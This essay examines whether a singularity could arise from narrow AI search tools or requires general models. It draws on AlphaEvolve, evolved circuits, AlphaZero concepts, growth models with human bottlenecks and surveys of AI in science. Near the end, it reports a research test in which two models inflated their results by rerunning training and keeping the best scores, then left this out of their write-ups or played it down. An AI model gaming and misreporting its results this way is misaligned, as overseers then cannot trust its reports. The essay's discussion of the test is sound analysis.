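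Switching to newer general models seems to have brought more progress than letting a fixed model rewrite its tools. Anthropic says that models went from low single-digit scores on SWE-bench, the source of the bug-fixing problems, to nearly solving it within two years. The comparison isn't exact, because developers also improved the software around the models during that time.

In a September 2026 survey of how far such improvement goes, Wu, Xu and colleagues conclude that some systems can improve the way they produce later updates, but only in limited settings. The studies they cover do not yet establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". The main constraints they identify are the quality of the feedback, interference between separate updates, and the lack of independent checks. A Darwin Gödel Machine that keeps improving, as measured by its own test, would eventually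 run into all three.

### Narrow by its goal or general by its model

There is a good case for calling AlphaEvolve narrow. In any one run, it tries to raise scores that people have defined, and it cannot decide to work on something else. The five-bit search had the same limitation. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve suits any problem whose solution is an algorithm that a computer can check. That range is wide, but people can also use a plain genetic algorithm on anything that has an evaluator, and people don't usually call that general intelligence. Setting up a run can also take a lot of human judgement. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

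On this reading, AlphaEvolve is the best evidence so far that a singularity could arise from narrow AI. One method has improved chips, data centres, AI training and other companies' simulators, and people only had to describe each problem and supply an evaluator. If tools like this led to a singularity in the broad sense, narrow AI would have caused it.

The argument for calling this kind of search general is that, although the search loop is narrow, its edits come from a language model with broad knowledge. AlphaEvolve rewrote a chip circuit in the language that chip designers use, and it rewrote low-level instructions for graphics processors in a very different one. Koza's team had to decide what the building blocks of each circuit were and how mutation could change them. Engineers who use AlphaEvolve can leave much of that to Gemini, which learned about circuits, processors and mathematics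 from a wide range of text and code.

If the system works because of the language model's general ability, its success doesn't show what narrow programs could do alone. The acceleration would have come only after people built a model with something close to general intelligence, as Good and Yudkowsky expected. The process would still differ from their picture of a single mind that redesigns itself, because the improvements pass through engineers, chip factories and separate training runs.

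The experiments favour this second reading. Random mutation fails where a language model succeeds, and stronger models do better on hard problems. However, the experiments don't show how general the model has to be. FunSearch's researchers found that their results did not depend much on the choice of model, as long as it had been trained on enough code. They got good results with StarCoder, which was trained mainly to write programs. A model trained only on code might therefore be enough for many of these searches. It would be much narrower than Gemini but broader than a chess program, because programs can describe circuits, schedules and geometry.

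### The route that AI companies have taken

The leading AI companies now say their models help build the next ones. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code added to its main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025.

Anthropic also gives every new model the same test, which closely resembles an AlphaEvolve problem. The model must make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of these speedups depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. But both models had the same task and evaluator, so the increase from 3 times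 to 52 times must have come mostly from the general model.

In another experiment, agents based on Claude studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They proposed and ran all their own experiments, which goes further than AlphaEvolve's search for a better program. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

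Google DeepMind's account is similar but less specific. Its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told Stephen Morris of the Financial Times (2026) that self-improvement was behind the recent jump in its models' abilities and the faster pace of releases. He added that Google would not give up human oversight entirely. He had reason to present the progress favourably, since Google's parent company had lost half a trillion dollars in market value in a single day the month before. On the company's podcast ten days earlier, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), he had said that AI agents controlled part of the computing power for developing Gemini and used it to run experiments, but that a complete loop, without human intervention, was still far off.

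Citing that podcast, Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that DeepMind used to have separate teams for projects such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and nuclear fusion research. The company now relies on one general approach for both science and products. This is the opposite of what Szabo expected, at least at one of the companies that had the most success with specialised programs.

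Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", and reports that Elon Musk agrees. It also points out that people still select the research goals and that AI cannot yet build a series of better successors with minimal guidance. So an intelligence explosion in Good's sense has not happened, and whether change is already too fast to follow depends largely on the observer.

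General models seem to do most of the work that these companies describe, including writing code, proposing changes and running experiments. AlphaChip still helps to lay out Google's processors, and other specialised software compiles and times the code, simulates the chips and checks the answers. The general models would make far less progress without this other software, but such software existed for decades without producing a comparable acceleration. Neither company has published how much the general models and the specialised software each contribute. Google has not disclosed how much of Gemini's improvement came from automated research, so outsiders can't tell whether it brought the latest models forward by days or by months.

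## Can inventions that nobody understands amount to a singularity?

The broad sense of "singularity" covers both change that people can't follow and change that they can't predict, which are different. Since the 1990s, narrow programs have been producing designs that their users can't explain. If such designs were enough for a singularity, one would have begun decades ago.

### Four ways to lose track

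Suppose a search program designs a water pump with an oddly twisted blade, and the pump outperforms every other on the market. People could lose track of what is happening in four ways:

- The pump is *unexplained* if engineers have studied the blade and still can't say why the twist helps.
- It is *unexamined* if nobody has yet taken the time to study it.
- It is *incomprehensible* if no person could ever understand it, however long they tried.
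- The world is *unpredictable* if nobody can tell what technology will do next, even if they understand each device.

A pump that nobody understands doesn't make the world unpredictable, because people can still measure what it does. The manufacturer can run it for 10,000 hours, measure how much water it moves at each speed and print the figures in a catalogue, so a farmer who buys one knows what it will do. Similarly, people took aspirin for about seventy years, knowing that it relieved pain, before pharmacologists worked out how.

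The world can also be unpredictable even when everything is explained. The double pendulum that Eureqa analyzed obeys well-known laws, but physicists can't forecast its swings for long, because a tiny error in measuring its starting position soon produces a large error in the forecast.

It is very hard to show that something is incomprehensible, because someone may understand it later. A proof's length alone doesn't show that nobody can understand it. One person checking a proof of ten billion steps at one step a second would need 317 years, but someone else might find a shorter proof or see the plan behind the long one.

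### A circuit with disconnected parts that mattered

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that a genetic algorithm designed on a real chip. The chip was a grid of cells, and software could set what each cell did and which neighbours it took signals from. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, so each candidate circuit was a string of 1,800 bits that gave the settings of 100 cells.

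The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, and hold its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times too fast to time the waves by itself. Many people told him it couldn't be done.

The algorithm kept a population of 50 candidates. It tested each one on the physical chip instead of in a simulator, playing ten half-second bursts of the two tones and measuring the output. The best of the random starting circuits put out 5 volts whatever it received. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit made no visible mistakes. The experiment took two to three weeks on an ordinary desktop computer.

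Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to see which ones the circuit needed. It used only 32 of the 100. Some cells mattered even though no path of connections led from them to the output, and fixing one of these badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, but he didn't establish which.

Nobody had explained how the circuit worked, but its behaviour was predictable within limits. It worked perfectly over the range of about ten degrees in which it had evolved. When Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb, or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a cold evening, the output began to flicker.

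In his paper, Thompson tested the circuit on a different region of the same chip. Popular accounts often say that it failed on a second chip, but he only expected it to, because no two chips are exactly alike. In the new region, the best design did about 7 per cent worse, while another member of the population was within 0.1 per cent of perfect. A further 100 generations restored perfect performance, so the search had adapted the circuit to the new region without anyone finding out how it worked.

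Engineers normally keep circuits understandable by dividing them into parts and restricting how the parts can affect one another. Thompson's algorithm had no such restrictions, which probably explains why the circuit was so small and so hard to explain. Even a very simple search with no intelligence can produce something its maker doesn't understand, as long as it is free to use effects that a designer would rule out.

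### Wireless chips from Princeton

In a chip that handles radio signals, the shape of the metal changes how the signals travel. *Survival of the Fastest* (2026), a Princeton thesis that uses genetic algorithms to lay out such chips, explains that designers therefore need detailed electromagnetic simulations, which are slow and take a lot of computing power.

A method like the one in *Survival of the Fastest* divides the layout into a grid of tiny squares, each with or without metal. A 20 × 20 grid allows about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ layouts, so nobody can simulate them all.

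Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton trained a neural network to estimate simulation results for chip designs, and an evolutionary search used those estimates to score candidates. The group manufactured several of the resulting designs, and they worked. According to Princeton University (2025), the designs often "defy intuition but outperform traditional chips". Sengupta went further, as quoted by SciTechDaily: "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

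The evidence shows that the chips are unexplained, but not that they are incomprehensible. Physicists know the laws that govern the signals, and a simulator that applies those laws can predict how each chip will behave. Engineers also know enough to correct the faulty designs that the program sometimes produces. But they have no short explanation of why a particular shape works that they could apply to the next design.

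### Detectors for gravitational waves

Gravitational waves are ripples in space from events such as collisions between black holes. LIGO, in the United States, detects them by comparing laser light that has travelled along two four-kilometre arms. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a computer search for better arrangements of the lasers and mirrors in such detectors.

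The search began with a grid of optical parts that can imitate many different detectors, depending on its settings. A 3 × 3 grid has up to 187 adjustable values. The program kept a pool of thousands of designs, worked more often on the better ones, and replaced a design whenever it found an improvement. This resembles a genetic algorithm, except that the program improved designs using gradients instead of combining them. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, mostly because the simulator was slow.

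More than 50 of the designs beat LIGO Voyager, a planned successor to the present detector, even after the researchers tuned Voyager's settings for the same task. The best design for studying neutron stars just after they merge was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. A detector that reaches 4.1 times as far covers about 69 times the volume of space, and the number of these events it records should rise in proportion.

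To make sense of the designs, the researchers removed parts that had little effect and traced what the light did in the rest. Most of the designs they studied fed lasers into the arms from the side, instead of splitting one beam between them. This strange-looking layout responds to a gravitational wave in the same way as LIGO and leaves one less thing to control. Another design used the pressure of light on 10-gram mirrors to amplify the signal about a thousandfold. The researchers recognised this as a new version of a known effect, the optical spring. In a third case, they gave up half the sensitivity to get a simpler layout.

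Krenn and colleagues explained three designs in detail, though they don't say how long this analysis took, and published the whole collection for others to study. Many of the other designs were still largely unexamined, but nothing in the analysis suggests that any of them is incomprehensible.

The work also showed that the evaluator's original scores left out the noise caused by heat in the mirrors. The simplified designs had far too much of this noise, so the researchers required longer distances between the mirrors and ran the search again.

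### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero taught itself chess without seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found many familiar human ideas inside its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that people did not already have.

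Researchers searched the network's internal numbers for patterns that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. They kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero lacked but could learn, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Another test removed concepts that positions from human games could explain just as well. Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

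Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to solve puzzles that illustrated the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

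In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square it will soon have to retreat from. The move provokes the opponent into advancing a pawn, which exposes Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. The grandmaster chose the natural move and missed the plan.

The study was small and had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from easier puzzles or from the grandmasters being more willing to look for strange moves. Still, it suggests that people can understand at least some of AlphaZero's unexplained concepts. The grandmasters could begin to use a concept before anyone could describe it fully, and Schut and colleagues warn that their descriptions may miss part of the concept.

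The results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never learn, because the researchers deliberately chose concepts that were easy to teach to a network. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network and could detect human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. People might still be able to learn the ideas the network uses there instead.

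### A world of local optimisers

Designs that people don't understand can accumulate without a general mind. In *The Anti-Singularity*, Zoellner imagines a future in which no theory explains intelligence and no single machine masters every subject. Most fields resemble biology, where progress depends on trial and error and a drug can fail after a billion-dollar trial. AI is still very powerful, because it can try millions of possibilities while a person tries one. It produces a vast number of programs, each adapted to its own surroundings, and people tend them like gardeners. If a program starts making too many paperclips, someone has to find out why, and there may be no simple reason.

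Zoellner bases this on computational irreducibility, an idea of the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A system is irreducible if the only way to learn its later state is to work through every step. The essay's example is Rule 30, which turns one row of zeros and ones into the next. A cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour is 1, or if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1, but not if both conditions hold. A single 1 grows like this:

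1 → 111 → 11001 → 1101111

A rule that anyone can learn in a minute can produce a pattern that looks largely random after many steps. If machines in an economy interacted this way, the world could be unpredictable even if people understood each machine completely.

A commenter objected that a general AI could still do the trial and error itself, just as a single species, humans, studies both biology and mathematics. The essay's opening example, a set of rules for playing the video game *Doom*, came from GPT-5.4, a general model. Zoellner replied to another commenter that an AI in charge of all the specialised programs would be as confused and inefficient as any bureaucracy. That might explain why specialised programs would do most of the work, but not why people would have to be the gardeners or why general models wouldn't build the programs.

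Szabo's remark that the stock market and the weather are already permanent singularities is a different kind of objection. If people have always lived with unpredictable systems, a few more may not be anything new. But the weather mostly stays within familiar limits. Nobody in Toronto can forecast the temperature on a particular day next January, but everyone there can prepare for the cold. Inventions can change the limits, as aircraft did for travel. Szabo's comparison works well for programs that compete to sell the same products at better prices, and less well for programs whose inventions keep changing what the others can do.

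People could also lose track because there is too much to study. Suppose specialised tools make 100 inventions a month and experts have time to understand 40 of them. If the tools' output doubles every year, they make 3,200 a month after five years, and experts who still have time for only 40 understand about 1 per cent. Even if each invention were easy to understand, people couldn't follow the change as a whole, so this would be a singularity in the broad sense.

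### Building on results that nobody understands

The tools' output can keep doubling only if the tools can use earlier inventions to make later ones. If a person had to understand each invention before the tools could use it, the process would be limited to the 40 inventions a month that experts can understand.

Two of the studies contain small examples of machines skipping that step. The program that designed gravitational-wave detectors could start a search for one kind of wave from designs it had found for another, before anyone had explained them. In the chess study, an earlier version of AlphaZero learned a concept from a small set of positions. After 50 passes through them, it played such positions as well as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. But both results stayed within one kind of system. The detector designs all used the same kind of grid, and the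 chess concept passed from a later version of AlphaZero to an earlier one.

Passing an unexplained result to a different tool is riskier. Thompson's disconnected cells show that a part can depend on something that its description leaves out. Suppose one unexplained part in 100 has a hidden dependence of this kind. The chance that a machine built from 100 such parts has none is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

With 1,000 parts, it falls to about one in 23,000. Engineers can test the finished machine, but if it fails, they have to find the fault among parts that nobody can explain.

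A more demanding evaluator would help. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that passed would be much safer to use elsewhere, even if nobody understood how it worked. But the tests would cover only the conditions somebody thought to include, and Thompson knew to vary the temperature because he knew about electronics.

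He didn't know how his circuit worked, but he could set the next problem because he knew what the circuit was for and where it would have to work. The physicists who noticed the missing heat noise likewise drew on their knowledge of detectors. So it seems tools can build on an invention even if nobody knows how it works, as long as someone or something understands its use.

A narrow program could choose some of the next problems by rule. For example, it might read a factory's repair records every week, find the part that breaks most often and start a search for a better one. It could do this for years with the same goal. But it would not find that the twisted blade in the pump would also make a good turbine unless someone had already told it to look for turbines.

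### Proofs that their authors can't explain

Mathematics in 2026 offers a comparison, although its AI systems are general models. A proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, can confirm a theorem that nobody understands. Later proofs can then use the theorem exactly as stated, without a hidden dependence like the one in Thompson's circuit. Mathematics should therefore be one of the easiest fields for machines to build on unexamined results.

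AI now makes it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. This worries the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, who give the reasons for their 2027 rules in *Explaining the New Policies*. They expect that most such authors couldn't explain the "natural next directions".

STOC's rules limit each author to five papers and make submissions public, with the authors' names. Its *Author Video Instructions* also require a video for every paper, usually 20 to 30 minutes long, in which an author explains the work. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Authors and reviewers can use AI. The public list still has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as each of the previous two meetings received.

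The committee's concern is reasonable, but the rules don't show that research would stall without human understanding, since they are partly meant to ensure that speakers can answer questions about their papers. A better test would be to let models choose the next problems and see whether the results were as useful as those from problems people chose.

People can also catch up quickly when a result matters to them. The AI-written mathematics that OpenAI released in 2026 included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson, a computer scientist, reported on his blog that his colleague Dana Moshkovitz had studied the proof closely with other experts, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. By early November she was giving two-hour technical talks on it. The group had help from GPT-6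 Astra, an OpenAI model, so AI can speed up people's understanding as well as add to the backlog of results they don't yet understand.

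## Do the research steps that machines cannot do hold back the rest?

Even with help from GPT-6 Astra, people needed time to understand that proof. If every research project contains a step that goes at human speed, faster machines cannot make a project take less time than that step.

Suppose a project takes ten months. Nine of them go on work that machines could take over, such as running simulations and searching data. The tenth goes on work that only people can do, such as deciding what to test. If the machines' part becomes instantaneous, the project takes one month, so research runs ten times faster. If people's part is only 1 per cent of the work, research can run at most 100 times faster. In general,

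greatest speed-up = 1 / h

where h is the share of the original work that people still do.

Real machines would fall short of this limit. If they do their nine months of work ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 months, a speed-up of about 5.3. If they do it 1,000 times faster, the speed-up is still only 9.9. Nearly all the time is then spent on the bottleneck, a step that the whole process needs and that nobody has sped up.

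Each limit is fixed, so runaway growth requires people's share of the work to keep shrinking. If the share halves every decade, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the limit doubles every decade, from a 10-fold speed-up to 20-fold and then 40-fold. That growth is exponential, so it is not a singularity in the literal sense. It might still become too fast for people to follow, which would be a singularity in the broad sense.

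### How a ceiling stops a runaway

A simple equation describes how technology can help to improve itself:

dA/dt = c · A^k

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast that level is rising, and c is a constant. The exponent k measures how strongly existing technology helps to create more. (It is different from Yudkowsky's k, the ratio of each gain to the one before.)

If k is below 1, technology keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. If k is exactly 1, the percentage stays the same, which is exponential growth. If k is above 1, the percentage itself keeps rising, and technology becomes infinite at a definite date. For example, if k is 1.5, and c and the starting level are both 1, the solution is

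A = 1 / (1 − t/2)²

which is infinite at t = 2. The table counts t in decades.

| Decades from the start | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |

Now suppose that people still do a tenth of the research, so research can never go faster than ten times its starting pace. With k at 1.5, it reaches that limit after about eleven years, when the level of technology is 4.6. Technology then gains ten units a decade, and after twenty years its level is about 14 instead of infinite.

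### What an explosion requires in economists' models

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, works out the conditions under which AI could make growth explode. It treats AI as the latest form of automation, in which machines take over one task after another. It defines a singularity almost literally, as infinite income at a definite date.

In one of their cases, machines take over every research task. Better technology raises output, and some of that output pays for more machines to do research. The supply of researchers therefore grows with the technology, and income can become infinite in a finite time. If machines take over all production of goods but not research, the growth rate keeps rising but is still finite at any date.

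An explosion can happen without complete automation. In another case, machines do only half of the tasks in production and half of those in research. Growth still explodes if a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises output by more than half a per cent, given moderate assumptions about how much old ideas help in finding new ones. The published proof contained a wrong step, which the economist Phil Trammell has since corrected.

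This result depends on how easily one task can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is zero, tasks are needed in fixed proportions, just as a car needs an engine and a set of wheels, and extra engines can't make up for a missing wheel. If σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for almost any shortage of another. Most research probably lies between these cases. A drug company with unlimited simulations may need fewer animal experiments, but it still needs some.

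From the formulas in Aghion and colleagues' model, we can work out how far research could speed up if machines did unlimited amounts of every task except people's share, h:

greatest speed-up = (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

| Elasticity σ | People do 10% of tasks | People do 1% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 billion | 10²⁰ |

The simple 1/h rule assumes that σ is zero. If σ is below 1, the tasks left to people still prevent an infinite explosion, but the limit they set may be too high to matter much for a singularity in the broad sense. If σ is 1 or more, they set no limit.

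Aghion and colleagues give a reason to think σ is below 1. If it were above 1, people could have made growth explode just by accumulating machines, without any AI, and that hasn't happened. This is a good reason to rule out high values for the economy as a whole, but it doesn't show whether research is closer to the top or bottom row of the table.

Some bottlenecks would remain even if machines did everything. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved only modestly. Carnot's theorem, a law of physics, limits how much of a power station's heat can become useful work. If an economy needs both computing and electricity, whichever is harder to improve limits its growth.

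Faster invention could even discourage the people whose work the process still needs. Suppose a machine invents something instantly, and a company then spends a year turning it into a product. If a better invention arrives a week later, the company may never earn its money back. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can taper off this way because nobody will pay for the human step.

The economist William Nordhaus looked in economic statistics for signs of an approaching singularity. If computers were becoming good enough substitutes for everything else, productivity growth should speed up, and a rising share of income should go to the owners of machines and other capital. Most of the signs he tested for were missing, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His tests predate the recent general models, but the same figures can be checked every year.

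### Weak links in past and future growth

Charles Jones, who helped develop that model, has since tried to quantify the effect. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) studies about 70 years of American growth and then simulates the future. It calls the tasks that limit everything else "weak links" and sets σ below 1.

They found that machines improve at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slow improvement to fast improvement. If automation had stopped in 1950 but machines had kept getting better at the tasks they already did, 87 per cent of the growth in private-sector productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. By this estimate, most growth came from giving machines new tasks, which suggests that better versions of existing tools would not be enough to sustain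 progress.

In the simulations, automation produces ideas, and those ideas allow more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past, this loop raises economic growth to only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy progress like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last weak links.

These figures are rough. The paper is a draft whose numbers may change, and its measure of past automation comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines took over and when. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". The assumption about σ probably matters more. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and the heads of AI companies to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger who heard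 Jones speak, expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario, because automation may come sooner than Jones assumes.

The history of computing so far supports Jones's view. In an essay that Conversable Economist (2026) quotes, he notes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. But most of those computers did only the tasks that people gave them, so this history doesn't show what would happen if machines also chose the tasks.

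### AI as a method of invention

Some inventions are methods for inventing other things. Hybrid corn is the classic example, because it gave breeders a method for producing a new variety to suit each region. The economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern argued that AI might be such a method, and one that works in many fields. If so, it would speed up productivity growth for a long time instead of raising productivity once, according to *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026).

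Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl built an economic model of the data-mining route. In it, new ideas come from combining old ones, and AI helps predict which combinations are worth trying. Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease is a small example of such a combination, since each half of the idea was already in print.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly as a field gains ideas. A field with 1,000 known ideas has 499,500 possible pairs, and a laboratory that can test 1,000 pairs a year would need about 500 years to test them all. If a mining program can discard 99 per cent of the pairs without losing any good ones, the laboratory needs only about five years. The program does not have to understand the field, as long as its predictions are good.

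If the field doubles to 2,000 ideas, there are about two million pairs, four times as many. If someone could try every pair at once, and a fixed share led to new ideas, new ideas would arrive in proportion to the square of the number of existing ones. In the growth law, k would be 2, well above the level required for an explosion. But the laboratory can still test only 1,000 pairs a year. Martin Weitzman, who devised the combination model that Agrawal and his colleagues extended, concluded that growth would ultimately depend on how fast people can develop promising ideas, because there would always be more promising ideas than anyone could use.

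A better mining program would also help with this, up to a point. If it raises the share of tested pairs that work from one in twenty to one in five, the laboratory makes four times as many discoveries from the same number of tests. Once every test succeeds, improving the program further can't increase the number of discoveries per test. Agrawal and his colleagues found that AI speeds up growth during a transition, which fits a tool that improves the search without removing the limit on testing.

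### Do ideas get harder to find?

The growth law's exponent also depends on whether the easy discoveries come first. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Vanderbilt University philosopher David Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, so that the remaining fish are harder to catch, whoever is fishing. He is arguing against the intelligence explosion, but the point applies equally to narrow tools.

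Thorstad takes his main example from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The doublings continued from 1971 to 2014, but research on chips became eighteen times less productive. Chipmakers therefore had to double their research effort roughly every ten years to keep the same pace. Thorstad cites similar declines elsewhere. In the 1950s, every inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one.

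Machines can remove part of this problem. One reason research gets harder is that each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier, and a machine can store and search far more knowledge than a person. Thorstad accepts this but replies that machines would still be looking for the same hard-to-find ideas.

He also cites evidence that exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasts. This is less damaging than it sounds, because each extra 400 points in a chess rating multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, argues more generally that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it.

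A reader of Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper offered a stronger reply. Citing work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the reader argued that growth can explode even while ideas get much harder to find, as long as AI can do most useful work and the proceeds can pay for more AI.

Suppose technology doubles only when the number of researchers quadruples. Human researchers take decades to train, so their number can't keep quadrupling for long. The number of AI researchers might, if AI also ran the factories that make their chips. If their number doubles every year at first, it quadruples in two years. Better technology then makes the factories twice as fast, so the next quadrupling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If the time keeps halving, infinitely many quadruplings take a total of four years.

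The reply is sound if machines can do all the work, including building factories and supplying them with power. If people still do an essential part, the number of people limits the series again. A participant who defended Thorstad answered that the paper is about machine intelligence, not the economy. That may be fair to the paper, but an economy that grew this fast would be a singularity in the broad sense even if none of its machines were generally intelligent.

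Another reader objected that the argument from bottlenecks would also have ruled out superhuman chess programs. Chess is a poor comparison, because a program can play and score a game in moments without waiting for anything outside the computer. A better objection in the same discussion was that researchers can work around a shortage. If they run short of data, they can look for algorithms that need less, or use more computing to generate some. This amounts to claiming that σ is high in AI research.

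### What holds scientists up

By 2026, AI was common enough in science for researchers to ask which steps of research were still slow. Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 American and British scientists. They also studied more than 2,600 specialised AI models and 15 million conversations with Gemini.

The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 45-hour week, that leaves 38 hours for the same work, a speed-up of about 18 per cent. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89 per cent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of that time checking the AI's output, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter.

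About 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. The simple ceiling predicts both a growing backlog and a later bottleneck. If a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and AI raises the number it thinks of from ten to twenty, it will have 120 untested hypotheses after a year. It will have made no more discoveries than before, unless AI also helps it choose better hypotheses to test.

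The survey recorded scientists' beliefs and did not measure how many discoveries they made. Respondents came from online panels, which Hall warns may overrepresent frequent users of AI. A growing backlog could also consist largely of ideas not worth pursuing.

Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists used narrow, specialised models to predict, generate and classify data in their own fields, and general language models to analyse results, write code and draft papers. They used the specialised models about as much as they used coding assistants. So narrow tools are still widely used in science, but they mostly speed up steps that were already getting faster.

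Scientists don't seem to be using AI for their worst bottlenecks either. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Anthropic analysed 207,049 research sessions with Claude and found that scientists used it most where it already performed well, rather than on the problems they called hardest.

### Testing whether AI can do research alone

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether general models could take over an entire research project. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. It compared their methods with one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no Internet access, and had to think of ideas, write the code, run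 the experiments and interpret the results.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and accounting for this lowers the figure to 15 per cent. The gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models then made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which rewards luck, as checking thousands of patterns in data does. Their notes indicated that this would inflate the scores, but Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

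Epoch AI also tested newer models whose training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding that method without attribution, but neither it nor Claude Fable 5.1 fully solved the task. So implementing the right idea was an obstacle, as well as finding it.

The test covers a single invention, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a broader test on the group's own work, including planning research projects. The best models earned 65 per cent of the available marks on average. If even the leading general models can't yet do all of this work, narrow programs would need a quite different way to do it.

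### More tools, or general intelligence?

People still do much of the work of running experiments, judging results and choosing problems. If specialised tools could take over all of this, people's share of the work could shrink towards zero without general intelligence.

Running experiments mainly requires more and better machines. The yeast robot Adam showed that a narrow system can plan and carry out its own experiments in one field. The biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that laboratories can automate only limited kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, that work with animals is much harder, and that automated laboratories can be extremely expensive. Cheaper and more varied robots would help with all of these problems, but they wouldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. A company could run a thousand such trials at once, but even a general AI would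 have to wait five years for the results.

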